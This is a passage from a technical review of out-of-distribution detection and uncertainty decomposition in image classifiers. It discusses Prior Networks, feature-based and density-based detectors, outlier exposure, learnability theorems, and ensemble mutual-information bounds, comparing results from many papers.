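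The network worked correctly as a classifier, since fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and a dog has both. In a similar test, a LeNet-5, a small early image network, learned to tell automobiles from trucks. It then labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks, so no score computed from that confidence could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

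These examples exaggerate the problem, because a network with two or three classes needs very few features to tell them apart. ImageNet's thousand classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a network has to learn many more features to distinguish them. Li and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on ImageNet networks.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

They distinguish label uncertainty (which known label is correct) from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty (whether the input comes from the training distribution). If these are different quantities, a classifier should be unsure how to label some familiar images and confident in its labels for some unfamiliar ones.

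ImageNet has many familiar images with uncertain labels, because it gives each picture one label even when the picture shows several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse on it. Li and colleagues identified these pictures using human annotations that list every valid label, and found that five networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet pictures. When they compared the multi-object pictures with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's thousand, the AUROC for telling the two sets apart was only about 60%.

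To find unfamiliar images with confident labels, they set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. A random score would accept 95% of the unfamiliar images too. They tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures (close-up photographs of patterns and materials) and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). They used four scores computed from the logits: the highest class probability, the largest logit, the entropy, and the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Each score accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. The table gives the percentage accepted for three of the networks. The largest of the three is a vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2 on 142 million images.

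| Network | ImageNet-OOD, highest probability | ImageNet-OOD, largest logit | Textures, highest probability | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 71.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| Largest transformer | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 | 34.4 |

The average therefore hides a large difference between networks. The largest network still accepts about half of ImageNet-OOD, but it does far better than the ResNets used in most of the literature.

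Some of these confident labels may be correct. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites earlier work by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that several popular test sets contain many pictures of objects from the familiar classes. This overlap probably doesn't explain the main result, because the classes of ImageNet-OOD were chosen to avoid it, and the ResNets accept more images from ImageNet-OOD than from Textures.

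The objection is stronger for the one test on language. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the same threshold, the logit-based scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, another dataset, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, and differs mainly because its sentences come from image captions. High confidence is justified when the model labels these pairs correctly. On QNLI, which uses questions and passages from Wikipedia, the scores accepted between 83% and 88%.

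The energy score is particularly relevant to Prior Networks because it ranks inputs by the Dirichlet precision one could compute from an ordinary classifier's logits. Ordinary training doesn't determine that precision, and the ImageNet results suggest that it doesn't become a reliable measure of unfamiliarity without training for that purpose.

These experiments support part of Malinin and Gales's 2018 argument. They show, with ordinary photographs instead of digits buried in noise, that a familiar image can be hard to label and an unfamiliar one can be labeled with confidence. A classifier that reports only doubt about the label therefore leaves out a real source of uncertainty. But the experiments also show that unfamiliarity is hard to estimate from a network trained only to assign labels.

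*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, found that familiar images the classifiers got wrong often had the same scores as unfamiliar images. Most of these mistakes (93.2%) were low-confidence predictions. The overlap does little harm if every uncertain image goes to a human, but it matters if the system collects more labels for one kind of image and rejects the other.

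### What the features still contain

A detector might fail because the network has discarded the information it needs, or because the detector doesn't use information the network has kept. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell them apart. No real detector has this advantage. Li and colleagues treat any error the oracle still makes on new images as irreducible.

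On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell only slowly with network size, and its AUROC stayed below 95% even with the largest transformer's features. Across the twelve networks, the best of six ordinary scores was consistently worse than the oracle, and the gap remained large as the networks grew.

"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the oracle's error. A linear classifier can only separate two groups with a flat boundary, so a more flexible one might find differences that it misses. The error is also specific to one network's features, and another network may keep information that this one discards. Li and colleagues found a large improvement in networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was drawn. But those networks had already been trained on the "unfamiliar" classes, so the improvement is weak evidence about truly new ones.

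The features contain much of the information needed to detect unfamiliar images, but which part is useful depends on what those images look like. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar dataset. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average and, for the transformers trained on ImageNet, nearly closed its gap with the oracle. But the directions that helped with one dataset made detection worse on others. The 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD, for example, made the detector worse at recognising Textures and iNaturalist.

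Defenders of feature-based detection have tried to improve it without that knowledge. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein trace the uneven performance of the Mahalanobis detector to large differences in the length of the feature vectors, which violate the detector's assumption that each class's features follow a normal distribution. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length makes the detector more consistent across networks. So part of the error that Li and colleagues measured comes from a poor choice of distance and is easy to fix, but rescaling can't separate dogs from cats if their features coincide.

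Balachandran found that a detector can also appear to fail because the test was built incorrectly. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, but the network had been trained on memos, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After the network was retrained without memos, the same detector reached 91.1%. The best simple distance score reached 93.7%, compared with 98.5% for a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar documents, so most of the original gap disappeared.

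This mistake can't explain the result for dogs, since the three-class network was never trained on them. Balachandran also finds a smaller gap of the same kind after correcting the mistake. Across 19 tests on seven datasets, a classifier trained on the unfamiliar inputs separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector trained without them matched it. Some gap is expected, because training on the unfamiliar inputs should make them easier to detect. The gap is a serious objection only when someone claims that a detector recognises every kind of unfamiliar input.

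### Training on chosen outliers

Prior Networks are meant to avoid this problem by learning from outliers. Li and colleagues tested two related methods, but not a Prior Network itself. The first method, outlier exposure, trains an ordinary classifier to give every class the same probability on a set of outliers. This is close to the control missing from the 2018 experiments.

One ResNet-18 was trained normally on CIFAR-10 and another with outlier exposure, using TIN-597, a collection of small photographs from other classes, as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and lowered it by over 10% on images from the known classes that came from other collections or had been corrupted by noise, blur or compression.

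The fall in accuracy is a problem because these shifted images still have correct labels. A useful classifier should recognise a blurred truck as a truck. Training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures seems to have made it worse at recognising shifted images.

The choice of datasets may have made the effect larger. Two of the test collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, take some or all of their images from ImageNet, as do the outliers. The network may have learned to treat the look of a shrunken ImageNet photograph as a sign of an outlier, even when the photograph shows a truck. This can't fully explain the effect, because the corrupted images are altered CIFAR-10 images.

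A Prior Network might suffer in the same way, because its flat target for outliers also pushes the class probabilities towards equality. But the reverse-loss networks of Malinin and Gales made slightly fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 than ordinary networks, while the network with outlier exposure made more. Those error rates are for ordinary test images, so they don't show what happens to blurred trucks. Training a separate output to recognise outliers and leaving the class probabilities alone, an alternative that Malinin called ad hoc, could reduce the risk, though the two outputs would still share features.

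The other method adds an extra class for everything unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines from CIFAR-100, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. They then tested it on the remaining classes. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

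The method fails easily when it is trained on only two kinds of outlier, and a realistic system would use hundreds. But Prior Networks trained on much broader outliers failed in a similar way. For example, the CIFAR-100 network trained with TinyImageNet outliers did little better than guessing on CIFAR-10. More varied outliers help only if some of them are close enough to the inputs the network will later receive.

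Training a detector on outliers that resemble the test images can improve its results. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 94.8% for a CIFAR-10 network on three unfamiliar datasets, compared with 88.3% for an ensemble of five. The last stage of the detector had trained on 5,000 house-number photographs, and one of the three test sets consisted of other photographs from the same collection. The result is good evidence that a network can learn to recognise house numbers, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise other kinds of unfamiliar images.

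### Can a single image be out of distribution?

Malinin and Gales treat "out of distribution" as a property of an input, but it depends on the source the input came from. A vertical stroke could be a handwritten 1 or a letter from one of OMNIGLOT's alphabets. Even if two such images are identical pixel for pixel, so that no detector could tell them apart, one may count as familiar and the other as unfamiliar because they came from different sources.

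One response is to define the term by where an input lies instead of where it came from. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, starts from whole distributions and considers inputs that have an arbitrarily small density under the familiar one. This definition is clear enough for a photograph of a lorry given to a digit classifier, but density usually falls gradually, and a normal distribution gives every input a density above zero, so somebody has to choose the cut-off.

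A low density also doesn't mean that an input probably came from somewhere else. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and half of all test inputs come from another source. Take the input −3, which is rare among familiar inputs. If the other source is a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, the probability that −3 is unfamiliar is

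1 / (1 + e⁸) ≈ 0.03%

because −3 would be far rarer still under that source. If the other source has mean −2 instead, the probability is

1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 98%

The input and the training data are the same in both cases, and only the alternative differs. So OOD uncertainty, expressed as a probability, has no definite value until someone specifies what else the input could be.

Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, accept this and defend detection on that basis. They propose choosing a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution and taking the ratio of the input's likelihoods under the training distribution and the stand-in. They argue that this method is principled and not just a patch for detectors that use density alone. The outliers used to train a Prior Network play much the same role as the stand-in, although the assumption about the unfamiliar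 distribution is then implicit in the choice of dataset.

The application also determines which differences count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If the two species are equally common, and every breed is equally common within its species, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that looks for rare breeds would then treat every dog as more unusual than every cat, which is useless for someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. That user needs a coarser description that records only "dog" or "cat", and the images alone can't show which level of detail is right.

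Researchers have not settled on one definition of "out of distribution". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a standard survey, says that the application should define the distribution and that for most tasks the term should refer to inputs with new labels. It also offers a second definition, which covers inputs "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) includes both new labels and feature values outside the training set. If trucks are among the training labels, a picture of a truck in an unusual style would be out of distribution under the 2026 definition but not under the survey's first. Under the survey's second definition, the answer depends on whether the classifier is able and intended to generalize to that style.

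This affects how one should judge a detector. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual tests depend only on the task and the training data, not on the classifier the detector is supposed to protect, so an image counts as unfamiliar even if the classifier labels it correctly. Li and colleagues would rather have classifiers handle harmless changes than flag them. They note that designers build networks to ignore such changes, for example by making them respond the same way wherever an object appears in the picture. The outputs of such a network are therefore unlikely to reveal those changes.

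Distributional uncertainty is still a meaningful term, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the familiar domain, the relevant differences from it and, for a probability, the alternatives. For data uncertainty, the classifier's list of possible labels already provides the alternatives.

### What familiar data can guarantee

Even with a clear definition, it might be impossible to learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* using PAC learning, a theory of when more data is guaranteed to bring a learner close to the best possible result. Their learner trains only on familiar, labelled data, then must label familiar test inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error, at a guaranteed rate, for every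 pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a specified collection.

If the collection contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where the learner has no real choice of what to reject. The difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. Suppose half of the familiar images and half of the unfamiliar ones are completely black. The learner should accept black images if most test images are familiar and reject them if most are unfamiliar. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so the learner can't tell from them which case applies.

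*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC, which requires no threshold and doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The need for a threshold therefore doesn't fully explain the problem. The example with the normal distributions shows why. If the unfamiliar source has mean 2, the best ranking treats larger numbers as more suspicious, and if it has mean −2, the best ranking treats smaller numbers as more suspicious. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no learner can get both right.

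Ruling out overlap is not enough. The 2022 paper proves that detection remains unlearnable for the collection of all pairs that don't overlap, under three conditions:

- for every input, some available decision rule rejects it;
- the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility that is finite for ordinary neural networks;
- there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept.

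Fully connected networks can learn in this setting if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10. With no overlap, a learner could succeed by accepting only images it has already seen, but a general guarantee would require roughly that many training images.

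More useful guarantees need stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some fixed distance from familiar ones, the input space is closed and bounded, and the familiar classes can be learned. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples then works. They also show that, with a finite number of possible familiar distributions on a bounded input space, detection is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest error on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. They leave open what happens when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are very similar, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

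Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion by using a weaker requirement. Fang and colleagues require one sample size that works for every distribution in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider learners that eventually succeed on each distribution but may need far more data for some than for others. In the table, the "support" of a distribution is roughly the region where its inputs can occur.

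| Assumption | Eventual success | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| Supports don't overlap | no | no |
| Supports are a fixed distance apart | yes | if the familiar support has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and one distribution has a smooth density | yes | if the familiar support has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the familiar support is convex | not in two or more dimensions | not in two or more dimensions |
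| No overlap, convex familiar support, and familiar inputs have a density | yes | no |

The first row is still negative, which disproves a conjecture in the 2022 paper. Any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many distributions of familiar inputs, and which inputs are unfamiliar depends on the distribution. Each positive row describes a property that limits this variation. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data happen to have such properties.

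These theorems are about guarantees over whole collections of distributions, so they don't imply that a particular detector must fail on a particular dataset. They apply to density estimates as much as to classifiers, and they still apply if a model adds a term for distributional uncertainty. They don't cover a Prior Network, because it also trains on outliers.

The assumption of a fixed distance also has to hold in the space where the detector measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network may provide this separation in its features. But the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks mapped photographs of dogs and cats to the same place in its feature space, even though people see the differences at once.

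## An ensemble tested on house numbers, and the 2026 argument for domain uncertainty

A classifier can learn p(y|x), the label probabilities for a given input, without learning p(x), the distribution of the inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue for modelling both in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Like Malinin and Gales in 2018, they argue for distinguishing three sources of uncertainty. They call the third "domain uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training domain, and express it through the input density p(x|D).

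### The third term leaves the label space

The proposal is an ordinary factorisation of a joint probability:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D)

The first factor is new and does not involve labels. The second factor is the prediction of a Bayesian classifier or an ensemble, which contains data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

The third term in the 2018 formula was a distribution over class probabilities, so even for an image of a lorry it covered only mixtures of the ten digits. A good estimate of the density is low for the lorry because no training images resemble it, and it stays low however many digit images the training set contains.

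"Uncertainty" is a slightly misleading name for this term, since someone who had seen unlimited digits would be sure that the lorry lies outside the domain. Aldomà and colleagues also average over the parameters of the density model, which adds real uncertainty. That uncertainty disappears as the data accumulate, but the low density remains.

For a given input, the new factor multiplies the probability of every class by the same number, so it can't change a prediction and matters only when one compares different inputs. The paper's entropy formula doesn't provide a score for that comparison, because it adds the entropy of the input distribution, H[X|D], to the average entropy of the labels, and H[X|D] is the same for every test image. A score for a single image has to use the density itself.

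The idea comes from Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), who proposed the same three terms in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, a workshop paper on AI safety. They took the name "domain uncertainty" from earlier work. They consider this uncertainty reducible, which would normally make it epistemic, but they reserve that word for uncertainty about the model.

They illustrate the difference with a curve fitted to points along a line. Few points lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so the density there is low, but the networks in their ensemble give similar predictions because the data on either side make the shape of the curve clear. Density and disagreement are therefore different quantities. The example doesn't settle which to trust, though, since the low density is a false alarm if the curve continues smoothly through the gap.

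### Five networks and a fifth of house numbers

To show that disagreement is not enough, Aldomà and colleagues trained five simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN house numbers. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds. They split predictive entropy in the standard way, counting mutual information as epistemic uncertainty and the rest as aleatoric.

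The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the photographs. They were more common among the images with high total entropy, but many ordinary photographs had high entropy too. Epistemic uncertainty rose roughly with the logarithm of aleatoric uncertainty. When the share of house numbers in the test set went up, the average epistemic uncertainty at a given level of aleatoric uncertainty went down. So among images with the same aleatoric uncertainty, the networks disagreed less about the house numbers than about the photographs, whereas a detector of unfamiliar images relies on them disagreeing more.

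House numbers make up a larger share of the images as entropy rises, so entropy does distinguish them from the other images, though imperfectly. If entropy carried no information about where an image came from, their share would be about 20% at every level of entropy. Aldomà and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the concentration of house numbers at high entropy as "a prevalence effect, not a discriminative one".

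A bigger problem is that the networks were poor classifiers, with an accuracy of about 68% on CIFAR-10. Networks that get a third of the familiar photographs wrong have plenty to disagree about before they see a house number. Better ensembles give a different result:

- The ensemble that Malinin and Gales used in 2019 had an accuracy of 93.4%, and its mutual information detected SVHN with an AUROC of 89.5%.
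- *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports 96.0% on the same pair of datasets for an ensemble with an accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 93.9% for a single network. These scores reflect confidence as a whole, not disagreement alone.
- In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), an ensemble trained on CIFAR-100 had 3.2 times as much mutual information on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones, although those two datasets look much more alike.

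The experiment therefore shows that disagreement can fail on an easy pair of datasets, but not that it generally does. Its weaker finding, that plain entropy detected SVHN better than mutual information did, also held for the better ensembles, including that of Malinin and Gales.

Aldomà and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they replaced the house numbers with CIFAR-10 photographs covered in Gaussian noise, and the disagreement separated the two groups even less well. In the other, they swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty rose, while epistemic uncertainty stayed about the same. They stress that the two quantities remained correlated from image to image. But the standard decomposition should also show a rise in aleatoric uncertainty alone, because swapping labels makes the classes overlap without removing any training images.

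### What M networks can add

The paper's theoretical argument is that an ensemble can express only a limited amount of uncertainty. Suppose M networks have equal weight. For each label, take the highest probability that any of them assigns to it, and let L be the average of minus the logarithm of this number, weighted by the ensemble's own prediction. Then the total entropy satisfies

L ≤ H[y] ≤ L + log M

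This is because the ensemble's probability for a label is an average of M numbers, so it lies between the largest of them divided by M and the largest itself. The mutual information is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks. That average is never below L, so the mutual information is never above log M.

For five networks the limit is log 5 = 1.609 nats. But the entropy of a distribution over ten classes can't exceed log 10 = 2.303 nats, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. Which of the two limits applies depends on the size of the ensemble:

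| Networks | log M | Largest possible mutual information with ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| 100 | 4.605 | 2.303 |

Going from five networks to ten raises the limit by 0.693 nats. Adding more networks doesn't raise it further, because uncertainty is measured over ten labels. Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the limit set by the labels holds for any number of networks and even for a Gaussian process.

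Five networks can still reach the maximum total entropy. If each splits its prediction evenly between two classes, and no two networks share a class, the average prediction is flat. Its entropy is 2.303 nats, of which 1.609 is epistemic and 0.693 aleatoric. So a flat prediction from five networks always has an aleatoric part of at least 0.693 nats, even if the networks were trained on nothing like the input.

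The limit doesn't by itself explain why the ensemble failed to separate house numbers from photographs, because a score with a limit can still rank inputs correctly. If the mutual information were 0 for every photograph and 0.01 for every house number, the AUROC would be 100%, although 0.01 is less than 1% of the maximum for five networks. The limit matters when many inputs come close to it, because degrees of unfamiliarity are then hard to tell apart. Aldomà and colleagues infer from the limit that familiar and unfamiliar inputs *can* have the same entropy, which is true, but it doesn't follow that they will.

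Their other argument is better and doesn't rely on a bound. If all the networks in an ensemble extrapolate confidently in the same wrong direction, they show no disagreement, however many there are.

### The "true" density

Aldomà and colleagues then asked how much a perfect estimate of p(x) would help. They removed images from the mixed test set in steps, most uncertain first, and calculated the accuracy on the rest at each step, which gives a risk–coverage curve. Epistemic uncertainty produced the worst curve. Aleatoric uncertainty and the highest class probability did better. Multiplying the highest class probability by the image's "true" density produced the best curve.

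This test measures the detection of mistakes on familiar images as well as the detection of unfamiliar images. At 68% accuracy, about 26% of the test images are photographs that the networks get wrong, and another 20% are house numbers, which always count as errors. Although the ensemble makes somewhat fewer mistakes than its members, roughly half or more of the errors are on familiar images. Aleatoric uncertainty is meant to find such errors, which may largely explain its lead over epistemic uncertainty.

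The larger difficulty is the "true" density, because nobody knows the density of natural photographs. Aldomà and colleagues describe it as an oracle that isn't available when a classifier is in use, but they don't explain how they obtained it. If they used which dataset each image came from, the improvement was guaranteed. Accuracy on the whole mixture is about 0.8 × 68% = 54%, and a score that removes every house number before any photograph raises it to 68% without identifying any misclassified photographs.

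An upper limit of this kind is legitimate if the reader knows the assumptions behind it. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) used a similar curve for the same two datasets and drew the limit for an imaginary classifier that labels every photograph correctly and rejects all the house numbers first. The 2026 curve shows that knowing an image's source would be useful, but not that any density estimate can provide that knowledge.

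### House numbers that look likelier than photographs

Actual density models had already failed on this pair of datasets. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign a higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow, which computes the density of an image exactly. The table gives the average number of bits per colour value, where a lower number means a higher density.

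| Training images | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and with a flow trained on faces or on ImageNet and tested on house numbers. It happened throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. But a model trained on house numbers does not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers.

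A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gives the typical house-number image a density around 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of the typical photograph. With ten classes, the highest class probability lies between 0.1 and 1, so it can change the product p(x|D) · p(y|x, D) by a factor of ten at most. A joint score computed with this model would hardly depend on the classifier, and it would rank house numbers as the most trustworthy images. The "true" density in the risk–coverage test is therefore unlikely to have come from a model of this kind.

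Even a perfect density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose that familiar inputs consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of ½. The unfamiliar numbers lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest. Their average log density is 0.375 nats per number higher than that of the familiar ones, which amounts to a factor of about 10⁵⁰⁰ for the whole input. Nalisnick and colleagues give a similar explanation for their flows, based on the means and variances of the two datasets.

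Almost all the familiar inputs in this example lie about 55 from the centre, although the density is highest at the centre. *Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as a matter of typicality. Ordinary samples have a density well below the maximum, so an unfamiliar input nearer the peak has a higher density than they do. A test of whether an input's distance from the centre is typical would catch all the unfamiliar inputs, which lie at about 28.

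Li and colleagues object that someone still has to choose which property should be typical. If a test uses the average of the 3,072 numbers instead of their distance from the centre, the unfamiliar inputs pass as normal, because the average is close to zero for both groups.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) list several of the many other proposed repairs, including dividing the density by that of a second "background" model, correcting for how simple the image is (measured by how well a format such as PNG compresses it), and combining several generative models. These can improve detection, but most use something besides p(x|D), such as a second distribution or an assumption about what makes images simple.

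### A good density model can be a worse detector

Li and colleagues point out that whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and that even a perfect estimate of p(x) gives only the denominator.

In their example, the familiar and unfamiliar inputs again come from normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2. The detector uses a third normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean m, and treats inputs with low density under this model as unfamiliar. The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of familiar inputs to the model, which is m²/2. The error is zero at m = 0, but detection improves as m decreases, moving away from the unfamiliar inputs, and is best in the limit as m goes to minus infinity, where the error is infinite. The table adds a second case, in which the unfamiliar inputs have mean −2.

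| Mean of the model | Error of the model | AUROC, unfamiliar mean 2 | AUROC, unfamiliar mean −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 92.1 | 8.1 |

The second case shows that the bad model wins only because someone already knows on which side the unfamiliar inputs lie. If that assumption is wrong, the model does far worse than chance. The correct density is never the best detector here, but it works reasonably well in both cases, which is a fair argument for using it when one knows nothing about the alternatives.

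Li and colleagues also found the conflict in real networks. They fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class in the features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. As the fit got worse, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Among normalising flows of different sizes trained on faces, those with the highest likelihood were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10. A diffusion transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, failed badly at detecting close-up photographs of textures but did fairly well at detecting plants and animals. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

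Another weakness of density is that it depends on how the input is recorded. Suppose a light sensor's reading x has density e^(−x) for positive x. A reading of 0.01 then has density 0.99 and a reading of 2 has density 0.14, so 2 looks more unusual. If the sensor records the logarithm of x instead, the density becomes x·e^(−x), which is 0.01 for the first reading and 0.27 for the second, so 0.01 looks more unusual even though the light hasn't changed. A ratio of two densities at the same input doesn't have this problem, because the change of scale multiplies both by the same factor.

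### Where density works

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) defend the use of density in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They prove that density gives the best possible AUROC if the unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the region where familiar inputs occur. In that case p(x|OOD) is constant, so the ratio depends only on p(x). They also suspect that the failures come from working with pixels, so they trained a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 classifier instead. Posterior Networks also estimate density in feature space. The table compares the diffusion model's AUROC with that of the best of six established detectors in each column.

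| Familiar images | Similar unfamiliar images: density | Best other | Very different images: density | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.2 | 81.1 | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.2 | 83.7 | 63.8 | 93.9 |

The feature density reached 93.3% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best-known pair on which pixel densities fail, so moving from pixels to features can fix that failure. On ImageNet-200, it was close to chance on the similar images, and a simple normal distribution did better than the diffusion model. Järve and colleagues suggest that their model was too small for 200 classes. Using features also gives up some of the independence from the classifier that made p(x|D) attractive, because the classifier may have given dogs and cats the same features.

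Inputs that are uniform in one set of coordinates are not uniform in another, as with the light sensor, so assuming uniformity in a particular space means choosing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. Järve and colleagues conjecture that there is always a transformation that makes unfamiliar inputs uniform, but finding it would require knowing their distribution.

For tables of data with a limited number of possible values, the joint probability is on firmer ground, because probabilities replace densities and the scale no longer matters. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, score a prediction by how much of the model's distribution one could replace with an arbitrary other distribution before the predicted class might change. The answer depends on the gap between the joint probabilities of the two most likely classes:

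Δ = p(x) · [p(best class | x) − p(second class | x)]

and the fraction is Δ/(1 + Δ). A combination of features with probability 0.1 and a 60–40 split between two classes has Δ = 0.02. One with probability 0.001 and a 90–10 split has Δ = 0.0008, so its prediction is more fragile although it looks more certain. This gives a reason for multiplying the two factors, which the 2026 position paper lacks. On fourteen small datasets, Detavernier and De Bock found that such robustness scores could beat entropy-based ones at picking out mistakes, with or without a distribution shift, and that combining the two kinds could do better still.

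Aldomà and colleagues accept that p(x|D) is very hard to estimate for images and text, and that more computing power wouldn't solve the problem. They reply that an approximate, graded estimate would still be better than relying on the classifier alone, and could be used to filter inputs before they reach it. They don't answer the objection that estimating density addresses a different question, although they cite Li and colleagues in support of their criticism of classifiers. They could reply that they want to know how well the training data support a prediction, not where an input came from. But then they would need a space in which high density means good support, and pixel space doesn't meet that requirement if house numbers get the highest density.

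The other objection they anticipate is that the joint probability mixes the sources of uncertainty. They concede this, though they had written in the abstract on the conference website that the product "fully encapsulates all sources of uncertainty". A familiar image split evenly between two classes gets the same joint score as an image with half the density whose label is certain. A user has to keep the two factors separate to know whether to ask for a better picture or reject the input. In practice, that means running a separate detector beside the classifier, much like the extra output for unfamiliarity that Malinin called ad hoc in 2019.

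## Benchmarks that test whether the sources separate and whether it helps

A classifier may fail to label an image because the picture is blurred or because it shows something the classifier has never seen. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, use these two cases to explain why the source of uncertainty matters. A blurred picture needs to be retaken, while a person may well recognise an object that is unfamiliar to the classifier. Malinin and Gales made the same practical argument in 2018. However, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the source of uncertainty might be irrelevant if an agent has to make a prediction anyway.

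The argument also needs scores that separate the sources, and decisions that improve when a system uses those scores.

### Two scores that rise together

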